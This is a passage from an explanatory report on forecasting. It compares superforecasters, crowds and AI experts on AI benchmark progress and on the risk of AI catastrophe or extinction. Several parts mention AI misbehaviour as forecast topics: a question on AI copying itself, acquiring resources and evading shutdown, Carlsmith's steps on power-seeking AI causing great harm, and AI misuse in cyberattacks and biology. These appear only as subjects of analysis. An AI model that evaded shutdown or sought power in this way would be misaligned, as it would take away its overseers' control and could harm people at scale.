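Disagreement between forecasts doesn't matter if every plausible number leads to the same decision. If the health department will open a testing site whenever the chance of doubling exceeds 5%, then 10%, 14%, 18% and 30% all mean opening it. If the threshold is 25%, the department would open the site on the crowd's forecast but not on the modellers', and the weight given to each may determine the decision. The official should then find out why the forecasts differ before deciding how to weight them.

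If the modellers and the crowd usually differ by 3 or 4 points, a gap of 20 points suggests that one has information the other lacks, or that they are answering different questions. They were answering different questions in Virginia, so an average of the two forecasts would have had no clear meaning.

Suppose the crowd has read reports of a new variant that the modellers left out of their model. If the reports are right, the chance of doubling might be 40%, and if they are wrong it might be 8%. The pooled figure of 14% would be a poor guide in either case, but a laboratory could test for the variant within days.

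If nobody knows the reason for the gap, Klein's "premortem" may help to find it. A team imagines that its plan has failed, and each member spends two minutes writing down why. An official could adapt this by asking the modellers to imagine that cases doubled and the crowd's best forecasters to imagine that they didn't, then comparing the two lists of reasons. A variant that appears on only one list is worth asking the laboratory about.

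## The pace of AI progress

As with flu, forecasters of AI progress quickly learn how they are doing, because new test scores arrive every few weeks. But as with ceasefires, nobody has a tested mechanism, in this case one that links spending on AI to what the next system will be able to do, and a new way of training can break an old trend. Generalists and specialists have both forecast AI progress for several years. Both have mostly underestimated it, and the generalists have usually been further off.

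### The 2022 tournament

The most direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Though best known for estimating long-run dangers such as human extinction, the tournament also asked about the next few years. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including some on AI, nuclear weapons and renewable energy.

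Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. A sample of the educated public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the typical participant.

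The two groups differed much more on AI. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
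| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four results came from the same run of improvement in language models. If they count as one piece of evidence, they favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by roughly 3 to 1. The ratio would be about 65 to 1, the product of the four separate ratios, if the results were independent.

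The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the machines captured 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected more technical change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts better only where change was fast. So the tournament doesn't show whether the AI experts knew more or were just more hopeful about their own technology.

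Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and trend extrapolation. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change", and none that it beat trend extrapolation. The baselines did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. These results cover all 38 questions, so they don't show how well extrapolation would have done on the four AI outcomes alone.

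### Forecasts since 2025

In 2025 the institute started a standing panel that surveys experts, superforecasters and the public each month, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Of the 277 experts who answered the second survey, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). The panel's "median expert" is therefore not necessarily someone who builds AI systems or tracks their scores.

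The panel's forecasts of test scores went out of date quickly. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The jump was smaller than it looks because the set had only 15 problems. According to a reader's comment on the post, GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each and, together, three different problems.

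The eighth survey asked about a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI system can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

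Going from 1.5-hour to 3.4-hour tasks by December would have meant that task length was doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would manage eight-hour tasks by autumn 2027, but the median expert expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028. Both groups seem to have expected the trend to slow down. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, and had also raised their estimates of AI's long-term importance more over the previous nine months. Any disadvantage generalists had in 2022 may have been shrinking.

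People who follow AI closely forecast benchmark results more accurately. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through social media and its newsletter, to forecast what AI would do by the end of 2025. According to the research group Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

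| End of 2025 | Value when forecast | Median forecast | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
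| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Some of the accuracy on benchmarks came from the survey's timing. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3's FrontierMath score had already beaten the median year-ahead forecast made before the announcement. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

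Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took 6 to 18 months. Todd was also one of the forecasters, and had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was quite possible. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's predictions, but AI reached 94% by September.

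The FrontierMath figures may not come from quite the same test. In June 2026 the benchmark's makers corrected errors in 42% of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Correct solutions fail when the answer key is wrong, so the corrections alone could have raised scores.

Todd's view of company leaders also looks generous compared with a stricter count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. Five had come due by mid-August 2026, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal was right. The wrong ones included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The list is weak evidence about typical forecasts, because predictions become famous for being bold.

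The specialists who came closest wrote a detailed scenario, *AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2025), in which AI automates its own research within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later update raised that to about 75%. At 75%, a development that the scenario placed 12 months away would take 16. They were grading their own work, and the result depends somewhat on how they group the predictions, but unlike nearly everyone else, they had overestimated the pace of progress.

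In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls this very unexpected and calculates that it puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. The most bullish of these forecasters had previously given even odds that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. By November, all of them thought this was likely to happen during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. The estimate behind this change is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

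### A mathematics problem solved 28 years early

AI researchers made the largest single miss, in mathematics. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 survey collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. More than 1,000 people took part in the December 2024 survey. Their median estimate of when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, Todd reports. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

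If the researchers thought the event equally likely in any year until it happened, their median of 2054, then 30 years away, implies a chance of about 2.3% a year, or 4% by September 2026. Other forecasts made much closer to the event were hardly higher. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. According to Alexander, the top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. The expert panel's median was higher, at 60%, but it covered a longer period, to 2040, and an easier question, whether AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one.

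One solution doesn't prove that these forecasts were unreasonable, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems, so bad luck is a poor explanation for their error.

Forecasters can also score poorly for being early. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks that as false. The forecast's Brier score is 0.36, while a 2% forecast would have scored 0.0004. Yet McLau was wrong about the date by less than a year, and the median researcher was wrong by 28 years. When a question has a fixed deadline, doubters score better every year until the event happens. An official planning for a new capability should therefore ask for a range of dates as well as the chance that it arrives by next December.

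### Why forecasts were too slow

Nobody has run an experiment to find out why forecasts of AI progress have been too low, but there are several plausible causes.

Generalists usually start from a base rate, and most things change slowly. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters estimated that AI spending would grow by 6% to 11% a year, and experts estimated 6% to 20%. Epoch's model, which extrapolated recent trends, used 34% to 91%, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Over five years, spending multiplies by 1.7 at 11% annual growth, by 4.3 at 34% and by 25 at 91%. An assumption of about 10% annual growth will be roughly right for most industries, but very wrong for one where investors are competing to build the largest computer.

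It can also be hard to tell which trend to extend. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last. Todd's forecasts often averaged the old and new rates, but the faster rate continued. Averaging was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, and it would have worked well if progress had slowed.

Another cause is linear extrapolation of quantities that grow exponentially. In Todd's example, a benchmark score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, so the same progress from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so it is safer to multiply the odds. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7% over about a year, which multiplied the odds by 34. Multiplying them by 34 again in 2026 would have given a forecast of 96% by the end of the year, while adding another 38.7 points would have given 79%.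 AI had reached 94% by September, which is closer to the first forecast, although the corrections to the benchmark make the comparison less certain.

Extrapolation on the odds scale isn't reliable either. Some people who forecast SWE-bench Verified scores for the AI Digest expected them to rise quickly towards 90%, as benchmark scores often do once they start climbing. The best score stopped at 80.9%, and Epoch AI found no clear reason.

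Missing technical knowledge probably explains some of the superforecasters' errors in 2022, but it can't explain why AI researchers' forecasts about mathematics were wrong by decades. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people who have best predicted AI's capabilities did so by trusting steady exponential trends, even when the resulting forecasts sounded like science fiction. That takes little knowledge of how AI systems work, so generalists could do it too. Reasoning from current systems' weaknesses seems to have misled people. de Neufville had doubted that language models could become top forecasters, partly because they seemed poor at producing ideas near the limits of human knowledge, but changed position after they began solving open mathematics problems.

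Experts may also hold back from forecasts that sound like advertising. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted AI's progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Readers accused Todd of believing company hype because of an article whose numbers turned out too low. Researchers who predict too little progress attract less mockery, though nobody has measured how much this affects survey answers.

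Technically cautious forecasts can also be wrong for more specific reasons. Forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench, a hacking test, partly because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that would invite scrutiny. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which it did. Many had reasoned that AI would struggle to invent new threats, but the rating could also rise if AI gave enough help to people with basic training.

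### How far the lesson carries

These misses are related, because the same improvements in models can raise scores on a hundred benchmarks, just as one polling error can affect all 50 states. Alexander calls AI "a forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere seem to fail every year, but also reports that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain. If one trend has been surprisingly fast, good forecasters would be wrong about every question that depends on it.

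The pattern began before the current surge. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress had also underestimated benchmark results. So offering generalists cash prizes and combining their forecasts did not remove the error.

Older forecasts by researchers look better, however. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared those forecasts with events after ChatGPT appeared and concluded that, at the broadest level, the researchers got the pace "just right". An official who now adds a fixed amount to forecasts to correct for everyone's past caution will overshoot if the trend slows, as the tournament's experts did on hydrogen.

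The next large batch of the 2022 tournament's questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Some of the newer panel's questions also depend on opinion, because they are about when most of its own members will agree that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of one such question in *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected that it confused forecasts of the event with forecasts of what the panel would say.

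Benchmarks also do not measure economic effects. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. On the wider economy, forecasters who expected slower change have been right so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none. One of the misses in the ledger was the prediction that AI agents would arrive in offices en masse in 2025.

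On some economic questions, though, forecasts of slower change were less accurate. The AI Digest's respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half, although they were more bullish about AI than most people. Many had extrapolated two- to threefold annual growth, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Officials should therefore expect fast growth when forecasting tax receipts from AI companies, but they have much less reason to expect unemployment to leave its usual range.

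### When politics affects the pace

Nardo argues that skill at forecasting AI's capabilities will matter less, because politics, geopolitics and the economy increasingly shape what happens. The evidence comes mostly from two scenarios. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, Kokotajlo correctly described chatbots, written-out reasoning and AI agents years in advance, but wrongly expected a surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. In *AI 2027*, China merges its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

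The AI Digest survey fits this pattern. Respondents who were good at forecasting benchmarks expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, more than three times the actual share. Some of those who forecast 5% or more expected job losses and worries about AI safety to alarm the public.

Nardo's examples show specialists making political mistakes, but they don't show that a crowd of generalists would have made fewer. The case for a crowd is instead that no trend line shows whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whether tensions over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips. The evidence on such questions is public and scattered, which suits a crowd, at least when the question closes within about a year.

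Political events can also break the trends that specialists extrapolate, so an official may need to divide a question between specialists and a crowd, as with the hospital beds. Suppose specialists put the chance that AI will do a certain job by the end of 2027 at 80% if the supply of chips continues and 30% if it stops. If a crowd raises its estimate of the chance that the supply stops from 10% to 40% during a crisis over Taiwan, the combined forecast falls from 75% to 60%, even though the specialists have not changed their estimates.

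## The risk of an AI catastrophe

The 2022 tournament that compared superforecasters with domain experts on AI's test scores also asked them how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and the median AI expert said 3%. The test scores were known within three years, but the extinction forecasts can't be scored until 2100, and if AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to score them. Officials deciding which group to believe therefore have to examine the reasons for trusting each one.

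### What the two groups forecast

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report the median AI forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. A catastrophe meant AI killing more than 10% of humans within a five-year period, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

| By | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, AI experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, AI experts |
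|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only 8 times for 2100, so the groups partly disagreed about when the danger would come. Timing doesn't explain most of the gap, though. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave forecasts on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

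The organisers couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earned more the closer they came to predicting the other participants' answers. People who did well at this gave lower risks. The median estimate of extinction risk was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they are a small community that often compares forecasts. Their success at predicting each other's views on AI is therefore weak evidence that they know about AI.

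Four months of discussion changed few minds, although participants could earn money for persuasive arguments. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their view, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) instead blamed the format, in which teams argued through written comments and could wait more than a week for a reply. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

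### A longer argument between 22 people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more contact. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about AI (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

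The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Every two weeks they held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. By the end, the sceptics' median forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them were responding to events outside the project, saying that governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

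Each group could state the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding is an unlikely cause of the gap. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

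The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals. Both groups used base rates, but from different sets of past cases, and no scored forecast shows which set is relevant.

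Participants then proposed questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. The table lists some of these questions with each group's median forecasts.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe by 2100 if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
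| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | 32% | 0.25% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |

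The METR question was among the best at narrowing the groups' disagreement, but they expected its answer to close only about 5% of the gap. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% can't expect to move much, because if later evidence had more than a 10% chance of raising that forecast to 1%, the forecast would already have to be above 0.1%. For each group, the most informative question was whether respected people on its own side would change their minds.

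OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 seems to have resolved the mathematics question. The sceptics had thought this outcome twice as likely as the concerned group did. Neither group had expected it to change their view of the risk much.

An official outside both groups could learn more from the METR question than either group expected to. Suppose the official gives the two groups equal weight, which produces a combined forecast of about 12%. If METR finds these capabilities, the concerned group will have given that outcome 25 times the probability the sceptics did. The official should then give the concerned group 96% of the weight, which raises the combined forecast to 24%. If 2030 passes without such a finding, the official should give the sceptics 57% of the weight, which lowers the forecast to 10%. This calculation assumes that the group that is right about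 2030 is more likely to be right about 2100.

### Whether accuracy predicts worry

The 2022 tournament offers a partial test of that assumption. After 38 of its questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on them with their estimates of long-run risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

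Officials therefore can't use these records to decide whom to believe about 2100. However, the test was weak because only some of the 38 questions were about AI, and the most and least accurate groups differed so little that any link between accuracy and risk estimates would be hard to detect. The questions that resolve in 2030 will provide more evidence about how forecasts five to eight years ahead relate to views on extinction.

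### The argument for trusting generalists

People who would defer to the superforecasters rely on three premises: that superforecasters have proved their accuracy, that their skill carries over to AI risk, and that the AI experts in these studies were already worried about AI.

The premise about accuracy holds for questions that close within a year or two, but on the tournament's resolved questions, the superforecasters only matched the domain experts.

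The premise that skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones is much weaker. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (Sempere, 2023) warns that forecasters may learn habits from short-range questions, such as expecting slow change, that fail on long-range ones. It quotes Tetlock's own view that nobody has shown an ability to predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. Experts have done fairly well 25 years ahead on slow-moving subjects such as borders, but the dispute about AI is largely about whether it will change slowly. Superforecasters also underestimated AI's test scores by more than experts did.

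Generalists disagree with one another about AI. Hadshar cites a Metaculus forecast of 1.9% for extinction by 2100, five times the superforecasters' figure. Samotsvety, Sempere's group of successful forecasters, also expected more transformative change from AI than the tournament's superforecasters did.

There is good evidence that the experts were not a neutral sample. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many members of that movement consider extinction risks a priority. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the 2023 project, recommended many of its concerned participants. The answer can change greatly depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median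 estimate afterwards was 70%, assuming AI development continues unimpeded.

Selection doesn't show that the experts are wrong, since some may have joined the field because the evidence convinced them. Rosenberg and colleagues also chose the sceptics because they had put the risk of extinction below 1%. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55%, which is 7.4 times the superforecasters' 0.074% and nearly the same ratio as for AI. This gives a better reason than selection does to suspect that part of the gap on AI reflects a general tendency among experts to give higher estimates for disasters in their own field.

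### The argument for trusting specialists

The argument for relying on specialists instead is that they understand the technology and have forecast AI better so far, while generalists can't use their best tool, base rates, because AI extinction has none.

Technical knowledge helps most in forecasting how capable AI will become. The sceptics mainly doubted other things, such as whether AI could kill people in remote places and whether governments would fail to respond, and machine learning experience helps little with either question. The specialists also disagreed widely among themselves. At the end of the 2023 project, the concerned group's estimates ran from 2.4% to 55%, and two of the 11 sceptics were domain experts.

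The lack of an agreed base rate for AI extinction doesn't make specialists more reliable. According to Kahneman and Klein, experts need dependable clues and prompt feedback to develop skill, and nobody has had any feedback on extinction.

The AI experts forecast AI's test scores better in 2022, but that advantage was in predicting capabilities, and the groups in the 2023 project already agreed that powerful AI would probably exist by 2100. The tournament's climate experts were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, so specialists may expect fast progress in their own field whether or not it comes. The AI experts' record is a better reason to listen to them about when AI will become dangerous than about whether people will contain it.

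### Carlsmith's chain of steps

Specialists can also show how they reached their number. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the risk by 2070 into a chain of steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. The first column of numbers gives Carlsmith's estimates for the first four steps, as Hadshar lists them, and the other columns show what happens if someone disagrees slightly with each estimate.

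| Step | Carlsmith | 10 points lower | 10 points higher | Half as likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI that plans strategically | 65% | 55% | 75% | 32.5% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| AI that never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that does but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
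| Some AI in use seeks power and does great harm, such as $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 55% | 75% | 32.5% |
| All four | 13.5% | 6% | 25% | 0.8% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate of an existential catastrophe was 5%, which implies a joint probability of about 37% for the remaining steps, from great harm to a permanent disaster. Applying the same 37% to the other columns gives 2%, 9% and 0.3%. Someone who finds each of the four steps half as likely as Carlsmith does gets an overall estimate 16 times lower, a bigger gap than the one between the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts.

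The chain helps people find the step they disagree about. Someone who thinks safe AI is easy to build can change the probability for that step and see the effect on the final estimate, just as Florida's reviewers could question one part of a hurricane model. But a hurricane model's damage curves are based on thousands of insurance claims, while Carlsmith had no comparable data on AI that seeks power.

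Forecasts that multiply a chain of probabilities are also easy to get wrong. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI would do great harm in 30% of possible futures overall, but in 65% of those in which safe AI is hard to build. If an earlier step in the chain already assumes that safe AI is hard to build, the right figure is 65%, and using 30% would more than halve the result. Adding steps tends to lower the result because people rarely call any step certain, and ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%.

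Both groups in the 2023 project used this property. The sceptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong, while the concerned group argued that survival requires many things to go right. If survival depends on five things that each have an 80% chance, humanity has only a 33% chance of surviving. Carlsmith's chain also covers only AI that itself seeks power, so it leaves out people who use AI to cause harm.

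### Models of misuse

Models of misuse can use more data, because criminals already attack computers without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a method that starts with choosing representative attack scenarios and building a model of each. The next step is to estimate the baseline risk with little or no AI from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. The method then involves choosing indicators of how much AI helps attackers, working out how each indicator changes the factors in the model, and simulating the result many times.

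Suppose the baseline is 200 attempted attacks a year, of which 5% succeed and do $2 million of damage each, for an expected loss of $20 million. If experts think AI will raise attempts to 300 and the success rate to 8%, the expected loss rises to $48 million. Because the experts are unsure of both figures, they give ranges. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value from each range, calculates the loss and repeats this thousands of times to estimate how likely very large losses are.

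Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect for one scenario in a Delphi study, in which experts typically revise their answers after seeing one another's. To produce more estimates, the researchers experimented with language models, and one expert checked the results for implausible values. That check would catch an absurd figure but probably not one that is double what it should be, and three such errors multiplied together would make the estimated loss eight times too high. Language models' errors also tend to be correlated. Still, an official can compare the model's forecasts with the next year's attacks, which nobody can do yet with an estimate for 2100.

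Researchers have begun similar work on biology. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites a paper from the same year on using tests of AI capabilities to assess bioterrorism risk.

### Biology as a partial test

Biology comes closest to testing forecasts about AI catastrophe, because researchers can check one step towards such a catastrophe in a laboratory. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 10% of humans by 2100, and 1% for a natural one. The organisers asked these questions in a separate survey because their funders worried about spreading dangerous information. The institute has since asked panels of experts and skilled forecasters about the biological risks of language models.

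Any forecast of a human-made epidemic depends on how much AI helps people who couldn't otherwise make a pathogen. Suppose forecasters put the annual chance of one at 0.2% and expect AI to triple the number of people able to cause it. If nothing else changes, their forecast should rise to 0.6%. If a trial shows that AI doesn't help, it should go back to 0.2%.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

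The result is evidence against forecasts that assumed those models would help beginners a lot, but it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. If AI had doubled the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial with 153 people split evenly would have found a significant difference only about one time in five. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, or about the much stronger models available by the end of 2026. An official who relies on a forecast of biological risk should want the trial repeated with more people and with each new generation of models.

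### Objections to putting a number on extinction

Some critics think nobody should state such probabilities. *The Doom Franchise* (Recht, 2026) argues that charts and simulations give predictions of doom an "illusory objectivity". It cites Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and the computer model that later gave similar fears scientific authority. It also calls scenarios such as *AI 2027* "design documents, not forecasts", because they draw on what engineers and executives say they will build.

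That is a fair reason not to treat *AI 2027*'s accurate predictions about computing power as support for its warnings. But a company's plans are a sensible basis for forecasting what it will do, and the objection doesn't show whether the result would be dangerous.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability hides how much is unknown. If a die has a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. CSET proposes giving decision-makers both figures, which it calls belief and plausibility. Reporting the risk of AI extinction this way would be more honest than reporting "3%", but an official whose threshold for acting is 5% couldn't tell from a range of 0.1% to 25% whether to act.

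Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, replies in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that officials already rely on unstated estimates. Officials who hold a congressional hearing on AI extinction assume that the risk is big enough to matter, and a number is easier to dispute than an assumption. Karger had acknowledged before the tournament, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because results come so slowly.

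Small changes in wording can also change the answers greatly. When the institute asked members of the public about the risk of extinction using odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. An institute employee expected a smaller effect among superforecasters and experts, who are more used to such numbers or already had views on the subject. But even a small part of that effect could be larger than the eightfold gap between the two groups.

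### Three questions about AI

The features that favour crowds or models elsewhere lead to different choices between them for forecasts of an AI benchmark score, a serious incident and extinction. A serious incident here means, as in the 2023 project, that AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days.

| Feature | Benchmark score next year | Serious incident by 2030 | Extinction by 2100 |
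|---|---|---|---|
| Tested mechanism | No, but a fairly steady trend | Partly, for attacks on computers | No |
| Quick feedback | Every few weeks | From smaller incidents | None |
| Usable base rate | Past scores | Smaller incidents and attacks without AI | None that both sides accept |
| Scattered public evidence | Some | A great deal | Little |
| Private or technical evidence | Unreleased models | Unreported incidents | Technical and disputed |
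| Changing trend | Possible with a new training method | Likely as AI improves | Almost certain |
| Rare extreme | No | Yes, though smaller incidents are common | Yes |
| Action whose effect is asked about | No | Only if the question compares rules | Only if the question compares rules |

To forecast the benchmark score, an official should extrapolate the recent trend in the odds and then ask people who follow AI closely whether anything is about to change that trend. A general crowd's forecast is likely to be too low.

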